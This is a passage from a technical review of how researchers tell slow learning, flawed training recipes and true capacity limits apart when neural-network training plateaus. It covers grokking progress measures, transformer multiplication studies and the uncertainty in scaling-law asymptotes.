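Other results in the study are better evidence than the comparison of model sizes, which did little to show why the search stopped improving at 1.54. On this task, the transformer's suggestions accounted for only one of 221 improvements in the best score, and the rest came from the starting examples and the small changes. An expert then supplied a staircase-like template for the arrangements, and the search reached $14/9$, about 1.56. This proved that better arrangements existed and that a different way of searching could find them, so the plateau was a limit of the original search, as the researchers had said.

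Too little training can also distort a comparison between methods. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* tested small networks as stand-ins for expensive functions. An optimization method assisted by a network solved 75 of 117 test problems, while an established program without a network solved 103. With a wider network and three times as many training steps, the assisted method solved 84, closing about a third of the gap. Most of the improvement probably came from the longer training, since width had made little difference on its own.

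The same study also tested denser supervision by training networks on estimates of a function's slope as well as its value. The method solved 67 problems without a network and 84 with one trained this way. When the researchers removed the slopes from the loss but kept the network and the number of steps the same, the method solved only 66. Someone who had tested only this version could have concluded that such networks were useless for the task.

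Differences in code can have even larger effects. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) removed skip connections from a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Each transformer layer normally has two skip connections, one around attention and one around the feed-forward block. The full model reached a loss of 1.48, but removing either connection, or both, left the loss at about 3.35. A model with 124 million parameters showed the same pattern, so the architecture appeared to need both connections.

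A second implementation gave a different result. When Babariya kept only the skip connection around attention, the loss fell to 1.58 (standard deviation 0.003 across eight seeds). The two programs differed in their learning-rate schedules, attention code, validation examples, and whether the input and output layers shared a table of weights. Babariya did not test these differences separately, so the cause is unknown. But a capacity limit cannot explain why the first version failed, because sharing a table only restricts the weights. A model with two tables could set them equal and represent the same solution.

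Before the eight-seed experiment, a repeat on different hardware had produced an average loss of 2.59, with one run close to the failed level. Babariya also reports that multiplying each block's output by two seemed to fix the model, but the other multipliers tested all gave almost the same training curve. The optimizer compensated for the multiplier within about 200 steps, so the multiplier could not have caused the improvement. If Babariya had tested only one value, the multiplier would have appeared to fix the model.

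Keeping only the skip connection around the feed-forward block still left the loss at 3.35 in the second implementation, and three seeds agreed to within a few thousandths. They agreed because the training recipe failed in the same way each time. The architecture can represent a better solution. If each position attends only to itself, attention can copy its input, replacing the missing skip connection. The current character then survives through all the layers, and the model can use it to predict the next one. Babariya found that models that see only the current character reach a loss of 2.49, so this architecture should be able to do about as well.

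Even a transformer without skip connections can learn with the right training recipe. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) describes one that starts from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the size of the signals passing through them. Very deep transformers without skip connections are still difficult to train.

### When a failure does point to a real limit

An ablation is much more convincing when it removes something that the task provably needs. In another of Babariya's experiments, each position could attend only to itself, so the model had no access to earlier characters. Its average loss over three seeds was 2.4909. A different design, which replaced attention with a block that processes each position separately, had almost the same loss, 2.4905. Neither model can do better than the best prediction from the current character alone, and researchers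 could estimate the lowest possible loss by counting how often each character follows another. When Babariya let each layer look back by one character, information could travel from up to six characters back through the six layers, and the average loss fell to 1.57.

Without such a proof, researchers have to test the other explanations one at a time. Qian and Wang (2025), in *Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement*, did this for a problem in quantum physics. They prepared groups of quantum bits with random sequences of operations, measured all but two of the bits, and trained transformers to predict the state of the remaining pair. The predictions improved with more data and larger models when the sequences were short, but stopped improving when they were long. They tried fifteen model sizes, from 10,000 to 12.6 million parameters, and report that they also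 ruled out optimization difficulties, the choice of loss function and the architecture's built-in biases.

This case is stronger than a series of failed runs because the same models and code worked on short sequences, which makes a programming error or a generally poor recipe an unlikely explanation. In a separate calculation that involved no network training, the quantum states also became exponentially harder to describe at almost the same sequence length where training failed. Qian and Wang conclude that the failure is physical and not a flaw in their learning method.

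To reach a fixed accuracy after long sequences, the models needed a number of measurements that grew exponentially with the number of qubits. They lacked data, and no capacity limit was found in the networks. For large systems, a bigger model or a better optimizer would probably not make up for the missing data.

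## What can be seen inside a model while its performance is flat?

Retraining a model under different conditions shows whether a change helps, but each test requires another run and leaves the stalled model unexamined. The weights of a stalled model usually keep changing. If those changes are gradually forming a solution, some quantity inside the network, called a progress measure, may improve long before the test score does. If a progress measure improves during a plateau, the current training recipe is still making progress, which suggests slow learning. If no measured quantity improves, the model may be stuck, or the researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

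Sometimes a model's outputs show progress that a coarse score hides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score improves smoothly but a benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from failure to success. Something similar happens when an answer has many parts and is scored only as a whole. If a model gets each of 12 bits right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 7% of the time. At 98% per bit, it gets the whole answer right 78% of the time. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) followed transformers that produced 12-bit answers to a parity task, and found that accuracy on single bits was rising well before accuracy on whole answers reached 80%. Scoring the parts of an answer separately takes almost no extra work, so it makes sense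 to try this before studying the weights.

The training loss can also stay nearly flat while a model's features keep improving. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that once a model gets every training example right, the usual loss measures only how confident the model is.

### An algorithm hidden in the weights

The best-known progress measures come from a study of grokking. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible number pairs. The model fitted those pairs quickly but took more than 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the others. The researchers then worked out what the trained network was computing.

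The network places each number $a$ on several circles, at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the position as a cosine and a sine. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, one of these identities is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

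This turns addition into rotation. Numbers that differ by 113 land at the same point on the circle, so the sum is automatically taken modulo 113. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because eight steps bring the angle nearly back to where it started. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

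Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, and deleting everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. They could therefore measure how much of the algorithm each saved version of the network contained. Their "restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorized answers.

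| Passes through the data | What the ordinary losses do | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorizes, and the five frequencies play no part |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | The memorized answers disappear |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was building the general solution with no sign of it in the losses. Someone who stopped the run near the end of this period would have discarded a network that already contained most of the algorithm.

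However, the researchers found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, which someone watching a plateau doesn't have. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, a measure that doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. But it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was falling too.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports a similar trade-off. One of its diagnostics refits a simple prediction rule using only the training data. In the transformer experiments, the refitted rule was always behind the network. When restricted to the eight frequencies that were strongest in the training data, it was ahead of the network in nearly every run at the point where accuracy crossed 50%. This version can be calculated without the finished network, but it requires knowing that frequencies are the right thing to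 look for.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures required a lot of manual work and apply only to small networks on one task. The measures also can't predict when the jump in performance will come.

*Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that some simple networks can learn relevant directions in their input while the loss stays close to that of a model that always outputs zero. It also warns against a common way of detecting this learning, which is to measure how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. That response depends on the output weights as well as the hidden features, so it can change even when the features have not improved.

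### Attention that improves before the loss does

In grokking, the model has already memorized its training examples, so the training loss gives little further information. Plateaus also occur when every example is new. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this case with a task they call the moving-window sum. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input starts 5, 9, 14, the output should start 5, 14, 6.

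The main model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which is enough to solve the task perfectly. It used a simplified form of attention without the softmax step and trained on 256 new sequences at each step. The loss stayed almost flat for a while, then fell abruptly.

Because each output depends on one or two known inputs, Gopalani and Hu could say exactly where the model should be attending. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs, their progress measure is the share of attention that goes to the right places:

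$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

The model learned early to copy the first number, and during the plateau it tended to repeat the same number. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Inside the model, the hidden states (the lists of numbers it keeps for each position) had become almost parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles, reached about 0.95. The model represented nearly all the output positions alike, so it had little basis for giving them different answers. Both patterns emerged after training began and faded as attention improved.

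The attention measure and the loss could both depend on something else, so Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention paid to the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the first step made the model converge sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

They also put parts of a trained model into new models. With trained embeddings and attention weights, the remaining layers learned quickly and without a noticeable plateau. With a trained feed-forward block instead, the plateau remained, and trained embeddings alone did not help either. Learning where to attend was therefore the slow part of this task. A measure that merely rose before the loss fell could not have shown this.

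The unmodified runs all went on to solve the task, so their plateaus were periods of slow learning. The experiments show which part of the learning was slow, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn. They also studied only plateaus that ended, so they would need to compare the measure between these runs and runs that stay stuck to find out whether it can identify a run that will never succeed.

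### Four-digit multiplication

Multiplication allows such a comparison, because the same small transformer fails with one training recipe and succeeds with another. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer without intermediate steps.

Let $a_0$ be the last digit of the first number, $a_1$ the digit before it, and so on, and label the digits of the second number $b_0$ to $b_3$ in the same way. In long multiplication, the products that belong in column $k$ add up to

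$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j.$$

Adding the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous column gives a running sum $\hat c_k$, which determines both the digit to write, $c_k$, and the next carry:

$$\hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor.$$

The first carry, $r_{-1}$, is zero. For $8331 \times 5015$, the products in the thousands column are $1\times5$, $3\times0$, $3\times1$ and $8\times5$, which add up to 48. Adding the 1 carried from the hundreds column gives $\hat c_3 = 49$, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4.

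Each digit can therefore depend on products from its own column and every column before it. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency. They had the models write answers from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper, so that the models could work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it.

The main model had two layers with four attention heads each and was trained from scratch on 80,800 examples. With standard training, its accuracy levelled off at about 1% after 13 passes through the data, on both training and new examples, and was no higher after 60 passes. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also stayed near 1%.

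| Layers | Training | Whole answers correct | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | About 1% | About 81% |
| 12 | Standard | About 1% | About 80% |
| 2 | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Extra loss on the running sum | 99% | Not given |

The high accuracy on single digits shows that the failed models had learned part of the task, and the loss for each digit shows which part. The models learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest. They never learned to predict the other four correctly, from the thousands digit to the millions digit.

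The highest digit also depends on every product, but a model can usually work it out from the leading digits of the two numbers. There is no such shortcut for the middle digits. With random digits, a model that leaves out just one product in a column will get that column's digit wrong about 73% of the time, even if everything else is right. As with sparse parity, the model gets little reward for a nearly complete calculation.

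### Two changes that made it work

One successful training method is implicit chain of thought, which Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first, the training examples include the intermediate steps of the calculation between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer are left. The two-layer model trained this way also finished learning in 13 passes, and then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

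The other recipe never shows the model any written steps. Bai and colleagues attached a small extra output to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ at digit $k$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2,$$

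where $\lambda$ sets how much the extra task counts. This probably helps because the running sum rewards partial progress. A prediction of 45 is better than 20 when the right value is 49, whereas the digit 5 is simply wrong when the right digit is 9. With this addition, the model learned the middle digits as well.

Either result rules out a capacity limit for the two-layer model, since the weights it ended up with show that a model of that size can do the task. Both methods count as denser supervision in the ranking of tests by how much they help training, and in both the help ended before the test. The 12-layer model's failure doesn't look like a lack of capacity either, because *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) had already reported a 12-layer transformer that could write the product of two 15-digit numbers directly, given a suitable dataset and training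 regimen.

That leaves slow learning and a recipe limit. The successful recipe finished in less than a quarter of the passes given to the standard run. The standard run also leveled off within that time, and its remaining passes brought no improvement. Some grokking runs took hundreds of times longer than that, so 60 passes can't exclude very slow learning. A recipe limit is still the better diagnosis, because the failed model had not even fitted its training examples and a change of recipe solved the problem quickly.

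The two-layer architecture could store and retrieve intermediate information, but standard training did not find the weights for it. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the work, wrongly attributes the failure to the lack of "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information".

### What the successful model had and the failed one lacked

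Bai and colleagues compared the failed model with the one trained by implicit chain of thought. In one test, they replaced one input digit at a time and measured how much the scores for each output digit changed. In the successful model, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits they should depend on, but in the failed model they didn't respond to some of them.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's hidden states, while keeping the model itself fixed. The probes recovered the running sum $\hat c_k$ far more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one.

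The successful model's attention patterns showed how it computed the sum. In the first layer, each head attended to two digits, one from each number, and the model stored information about their product at the current position. In the second layer, the heads collected the required products from those positions. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as the sum for the tens column. The model retrieved $a_2b_0$ from the position where it had read $b_0$, and the other two products from the position where it had read $b_2$. The model with the extra loss developed a similar arrangement, along with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

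Such differences don't prove what caused the failure, because a model that can multiply will contain running sums and one that can't will probably lack them, whatever went wrong in training. The extra loss is better evidence, because Bai and colleagues chose it based on what they had found, and it worked. But they report no comparison with a different extra target, such as the separate products. Their result shows that help with the running sum is sufficient, but other kinds of help may work equally well.

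The researchers describe the failed model as stuck in a local optimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse, but their measurements don't establish this. The middle digits kept producing gradients throughout the plateau, and the researchers did not examine the shape of the loss around the final weights. The model could equally have been near a saddle point, or on a slope too gentle to make a noticeable difference in 60 passes.

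### Later work on multiplication

An earlier paper, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), found a similar pattern of errors, with the lowest accuracy on the digits where the most products overlap. It concluded that a one-layer transformer lacks the capacity for the intermediate steps. That may be true, but the errors aren't enough to show it, because Bai and colleagues' two-layer model also failed on the middle digits even though it had the capacity. The 2024 paper itself identified problems with the training recipe, including the order of the answer digits and training directly on the hardest problems.

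In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, Wei (2026) disputes that long-range dependencies make multiplication hard. Wei arranged the products of two binary numbers in a grid, so that long multiplication needs only repeated exchanges between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for these exchanges from numbers of two to six bits. It then applied the rule repeatedly to multiply numbers of up to 4,096 bits, with no errors in the tests.

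This is good evidence that the long-range dependency comes from how the problem is set up. It doesn't offer a competing explanation for the transformer's failure, because Wei changed several things at once. The grid already contains all the products, the network can take more steps for longer numbers, and training supplied the correct result of every step. Transformers given the same grid also learned the individual steps perfectly, but made errors when they had to apply them repeatedly on larger grids. Wei agrees that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication at a fixed length, and cites a study that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several training changes.

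Even the spacing of the digits can affect how well a model learns. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems, with the answers written from the first digit to the last. Without spaces between digits, the model got 1% of answers right, and its middle digits never converged. With spaces, three seeds reached 78%, 80% and 89%, and the middle digits were again the last to improve.

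Spaces give the model extra positions to compute with, which can increase what it can express, as pause tokens can. The result with spaces therefore does not prove that the compact version had the capacity. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the model a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the current one, but they did not test this against other explanations. They also ran the compact version only once.

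Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Learning through Internalization*, that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn sparse parity when written steps are gradually removed during training. The model first learns the answer with the steps written out, then learns to compute it directly as the steps are removed. Learning sparse parity from answers alone is computationally hard.

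The researchers also found that, when transformers had to track a changing state over up to 25 inputs, accuracy on inputs with different statistics from the training data fell as more steps were removed. The model can end up with a shortcut that works mainly on familiar inputs. A perfect score after this kind of training proves that the model has the capacity to solve the test problems, but it may not have learned a general method.

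### When researchers find nothing

A null result from a probe or a progress measure is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. Satariyan and colleagues' work on carries shows how a search can miss something. They located each carry in their successful model with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one problem into another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Copying the state at the space just before the thousands digit changed that digit to the one implied by the other problem's carry in 46% of cases after the third layer and 84% after the fifth.

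This worked because they paired problems whose column sums were equal or nearly equal. For the next digit up, using the average state of unmatched problems produced the expected digit only about 10% of the time, compared with 85–95% for matched pairs. From the averages, they might have concluded that the model did not use carries at all. They could also have missed this digit's carry by looking in the obvious place, because the model stored it at the space before the neighbouring digit until after the fourth layer.

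Even established progress measures can stay flat until a run is about to succeed. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). One network fitted its training examples after 375 passes through them but needed about 9,600 to reach 95% accuracy on new ones. In four such runs, a version of Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, adapted to the task, started to fall only about 50 passes before the ordinary test loss did. A measure based on Barak and colleagues' work, which tracks how strongly a hidden layer represents the correct rule, also stayed near zero for nearly the whole plateau.

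The network's response to weight decay had nevertheless changed much earlier. Lin and Wang copied the network at many points along the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy for 500 passes, and then let training continue as before. Early on, the size of the change had no consistent effect on when the copies generalized. From about 5,000 passes, adding more weight decay consistently made a copy generalize sooner, and removing more made it generalize later. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 passes before accuracy reached 90%.

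The method can't predict whether a stalled run will succeed, because it requires knowing when each copy generalized. For two of the three tasks, Lin and Wang also selected runs that showed clear grokking. But their result shows that relevant change can continue for thousands of passes without appearing in the standard measures.

A rising internal measure does not guarantee that the model will reach its target. In Gning and Dohmatob's model of grokking, the useful feature still grows when weight decay is slightly too high, but not enough to reach 95% accuracy.

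### A stall that remains unexplained

Even a detailed study of a model's development may not show why the model stopped improving. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 examples. In each sequence, a hidden list of eight numbers determined how the outputs depended on the inputs, apart from some noise. Each hidden list came from a fixed collection of $M$ lists. The model had to predict each output from the examples before it.

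A model can approach this with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any hidden list, or it can memorize the collection and work out which members fit the examples so far. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training distribution for every finite $M$, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

With up to 128 lists, the trained models behaved like the memorizing solution. Many had first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With 362 or more lists, they stayed with ridge regression until training ended, although a better solution existed in principle. Carroll and colleagues considered several explanations.

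- **Limited capacity.** Smaller transformers stopped memorizing at slightly smaller values of $M$, which suggests that size may matter. But bigger models often learn faster too, so this is also what slow learning could look like. Storage is an unlikely limit, because 362 lists contain only 2,896 numbers and the main model had 2.65 million parameters. If there is a capacity limit, it is more likely to be in comparing the examples with hundreds of lists at once.
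- **Too little training.** The models took longer to start moving away from ridge regression as $M$ increased, so those with the most lists may have needed more time. Against this, the last models to make the move did so well before the end of training.
- **Loss of plasticity.** The models may have become less able to change. In a similar but smaller transformer, an earlier study had found that many weights collapsed towards zero late in training. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of a similar change at very roughly the point where the models with more lists would have had to start memorizing.

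They also considered that the theory behind their prediction, which describes an idealized statistical learner, may not apply to gradient descent. They reached no firm conclusion.

Their main internal measurement was the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's effective number of parameters from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Unlike the measures for modular addition, it can be used without knowing the solution, but it was harder to interpret. For some values of $M$, it jumped at about the time the model began to switch from ridge regression to memorizing. For larger values, the jump was weak or absent, although the models' behaviour showed the same switch.

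Researchers might settle the question with a different experiment, in which they start with a model that has memorized 128 lists and gradually add new ones. If it reached a lower loss than ridge regression with 362 lists, limited capacity could not have been why the original model failed.

### Large language models

There is much less evidence of this kind for large models. Gopalani and Hu examined early versions of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found the same near-parallel hidden states as in their small transformers. The average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These results come from the very beginning of pretraining, when the models could barely produce text, so they do little to explain why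 a trained model might stall on a particular skill.

Studying a small model may not help researchers decide what to look for in a large one, either. Satariyan and colleagues found that their transformers learned to represent carries, but also cite work showing that pretrained language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb for different ranges of numbers. A search for carries in such a model could find none, even on problems the model gets right. For most skills, there is no known algorithm to search for. Gopalani and Hu could calculate their attention measure because they knew which two numbers each output depended on, but nobody knows the equivalent dependencies for writing a computer program.

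## Can scaling curves show where a ceiling lies?

Researchers can rarely see what is happening inside a large model during a plateau, but they have trained many such models and recorded how well each one did. A scaling law is a formula fitted to these records. It predicts a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on, so developers can use cheap runs to plan an expensive one. The fitted curve has an asymptote, the loss it approaches as size or data grows without bound. This asymptote is not a ceiling on what models can do, though it is easy to mistake for one.

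### The loss formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers often call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $T$ tokens, it predicts a loss of

$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}.$$

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers fit the five constants to measured losses.

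Only a larger model reduces the size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, and only more training text reduces the data term, $B/T^{\beta}$. The constant $E$ would remain even with unlimited model size and training text, so researchers call it the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even with a perfect predictor. They attribute the size term to the limited set of functions that a model of size $N$ can express, and the data term to training for a single pass over a finite amount of text.

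This resembles how Bottou and Bousquet divide error, except that the data term combines estimation and optimization error. In a single pass, more text also means more training steps, so the formula can't distinguish a model that needs more examples from one that only needs more steps.

Godey and colleagues fitted the formula to the Pythia models and got $E=1.69$, $A=119.09$, $\alpha=0.246$, $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$. For the 410-million-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss divides as follows.

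| Part of the loss | Value | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | Nothing in the formula |
| Size term | 0.91 | More parameters |
| Data term | 0.25 | More training text |
| **Total** | **2.85** | |

Doubling the number of parameters would lower the predicted loss by 0.14, and doubling the text would lower it by 0.04. With unlimited text, a model of this size would still have a loss of 2.60. The size term would not fall to 0.25 until the model had about 75 billion parameters. On these figures, the model is limited mainly by its size rather than by the amount of text.

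### Why the split describes a recipe

The size term is the extra loss that the formula predicts for models of this size trained in the same way on unlimited text. It doesn't measure a capacity limit, because some of that loss may come from the recipe's failure to find better solutions that the weights could represent. The formula would include this loss in the size term as long as the loss shrank steadily in larger models, which could happen because larger models are often easier to train.

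Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, state that any such fit depends on the architecture family, the training data and the training recipe, including the optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They call their version of the size term "undercapacity", but the name doesn't show that capacity is the cause. Tuning alone changed such a law a great deal in Basareh and colleagues' experiments on memorizing facts.

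An experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows that even an asymptote can depend on the training recipe. With a fixed amount of text, the researchers estimated the loss that a single model would approach as its size grew without bound. They then trained copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds and combined the copies' predictions. As the number of copies grew, the loss approached a lower asymptote. The first asymptote was already for a model of unlimited size, so a lack of parameters can't explain why it was higher.

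Another weakness of the Pythia split is that Godey and colleagues fitted only $A$ and $\alpha$, and took the other three constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to different models. One of those constants, the irreducible loss of 1.69, may not be right for Pythia's data, because loss per token depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. The smaller Pythia models also deteriorated late in training, so their final losses were about 8% worse than the curve predicted.

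### How well do the data determine the asymptote?

Very different asymptotes can fit the same measurements. Suppose we keep Pythia's data term and compare two formulas for the rest of the loss:

$$1.69 + \frac{119.09}{N^{0.246}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.40 + \frac{31.6}{N^{0.165}}.$$

Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the range of the Pythia models used, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02, less than 1% of the loss. Small errors in measurement or fitting could hide such a difference. Yet their asymptotes differ by 0.29, and even at a trillion parameters the curves are only about 0.09 apart.

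Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same ambiguity in real training runs. They added one exponent, $k$, to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,T) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

With $k=1$, this is the original law. On two large collections of runs, the best value of $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45. Using the fitted value lowered the estimated irreducible loss from 1.75 to 1.14 in one collection, and from 0.45 to 0.03 in the other. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible. Videau and colleagues therefore do not conclude from the near-zero estimate that text is almost perfectly predictable.

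On the first collection, the original law accounted for 99.2% of the variation in loss among held-out runs inside the range used for fitting. But on three much larger runs, its average error was 5.17%, compared with 0.70% for the new formula. (On the other collection, the two formulas did about equally well on the largest runs.) A close fit within the measured range is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict loss accurately beyond it.

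The new exponent also means that the loss has no single correct division into a part due to size and a part due to data. Suppose that $k=0.4$ and that the size and data terms inside the brackets both equal 1. The reducible loss is then $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32. Removing either term lowers it by 0.32, to 1, and removing the other then lowers it by 1, to 0. Whichever term we remove first therefore appears to matter much less.

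*Predict before you train* (2026) treats this uncertainty more cautiously than most scaling studies. The researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to models that sort particle-physics events into 210 classes. Some overlap between the classes is unavoidable, so the true irreducible loss is above zero. Estimates of it ranged from 0 to about 0.2 depending on the fitting method and the subset of runs, with almost no change in the quality of the fit, so the researchers reported only an upper limit of 0.2.

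### Newer formulas

Several groups proposed replacements for the Chinchilla law in 2026. Bryant and Liu's formula is the most relevant to diagnosing a stall because it distinguishes the number of different training examples, $D$, from the total number seen, $T$, which counts repeats:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and $h$ is the sum of three terms. Too few parameters contribute $a/N^{\alpha}$, too little training contributes $b/T^{\beta}$, and overfitting contributes $cN^{\gamma}/D^{\delta}$, which grows with model size and shrinks as the number of distinct examples increases. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation to more compute or data. It can help researchers decide whether to repeat existing data or collect more, but its constants still apply to only one recipe.

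*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more flexible formula that lets the curve bend several times and can include settings such as the learning rate. On 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, it extrapolated better than all the alternatives tested.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that a small neural network fitted measured losses better than the Chinchilla formula did. They also warn that omitting the irreducible loss from a fit can make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between fitted and predicted runs grew, and that a model based on a simplified account of training extrapolated better. Better predictions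 of the next few runs help developers, but they don't show where the loss will level off.

### From loss to tasks

People who ask about ceilings usually care about what a model can do, but a lower loss does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. Loss and performance can be closely related. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks in which a measure of loss had a correlation of about −0.95 with the scores. For individual tasks, though, the relationship is often irregular.

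Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a predictable trend on only 18 of them, or 39%. On these tasks, accuracy plotted against a simple transformation of the loss was close to a straight line. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as the loss improves.
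- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** there is a trend, but individual models are scattered widely around it.
- **Trendless:** performance has no clear relationship to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance is flat over a range of losses and then rises steeply.

A task can move from one group to another when the experiment changes. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was nonmonotonic in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used different models, prompts and answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one study because the study's models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range. Taking the flat BoolQ results as a ceiling would therefore have been a mistake. Lourie and colleagues left out another task because the software behind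 some of the original results had incorrect answers marked as correct.

Breakthrough tasks are the hardest to judge in advance. A simple description of one is

$$\text{score} = b + a\,\max(L^{*}-L,\,0),$$

where $b$ is the score from guessing, $L^{*}$ is the loss at which improvement begins, and $a$ is how fast the score then rises. Until the loss falls to $L^{*}$, the score is $b$ whatever the values of $a$ and $L^{*}$. If every model so far has a loss above 2.1 and scores at chance, the break could come at 2.0, at 1.5 or never. All three possibilities fit the data perfectly.

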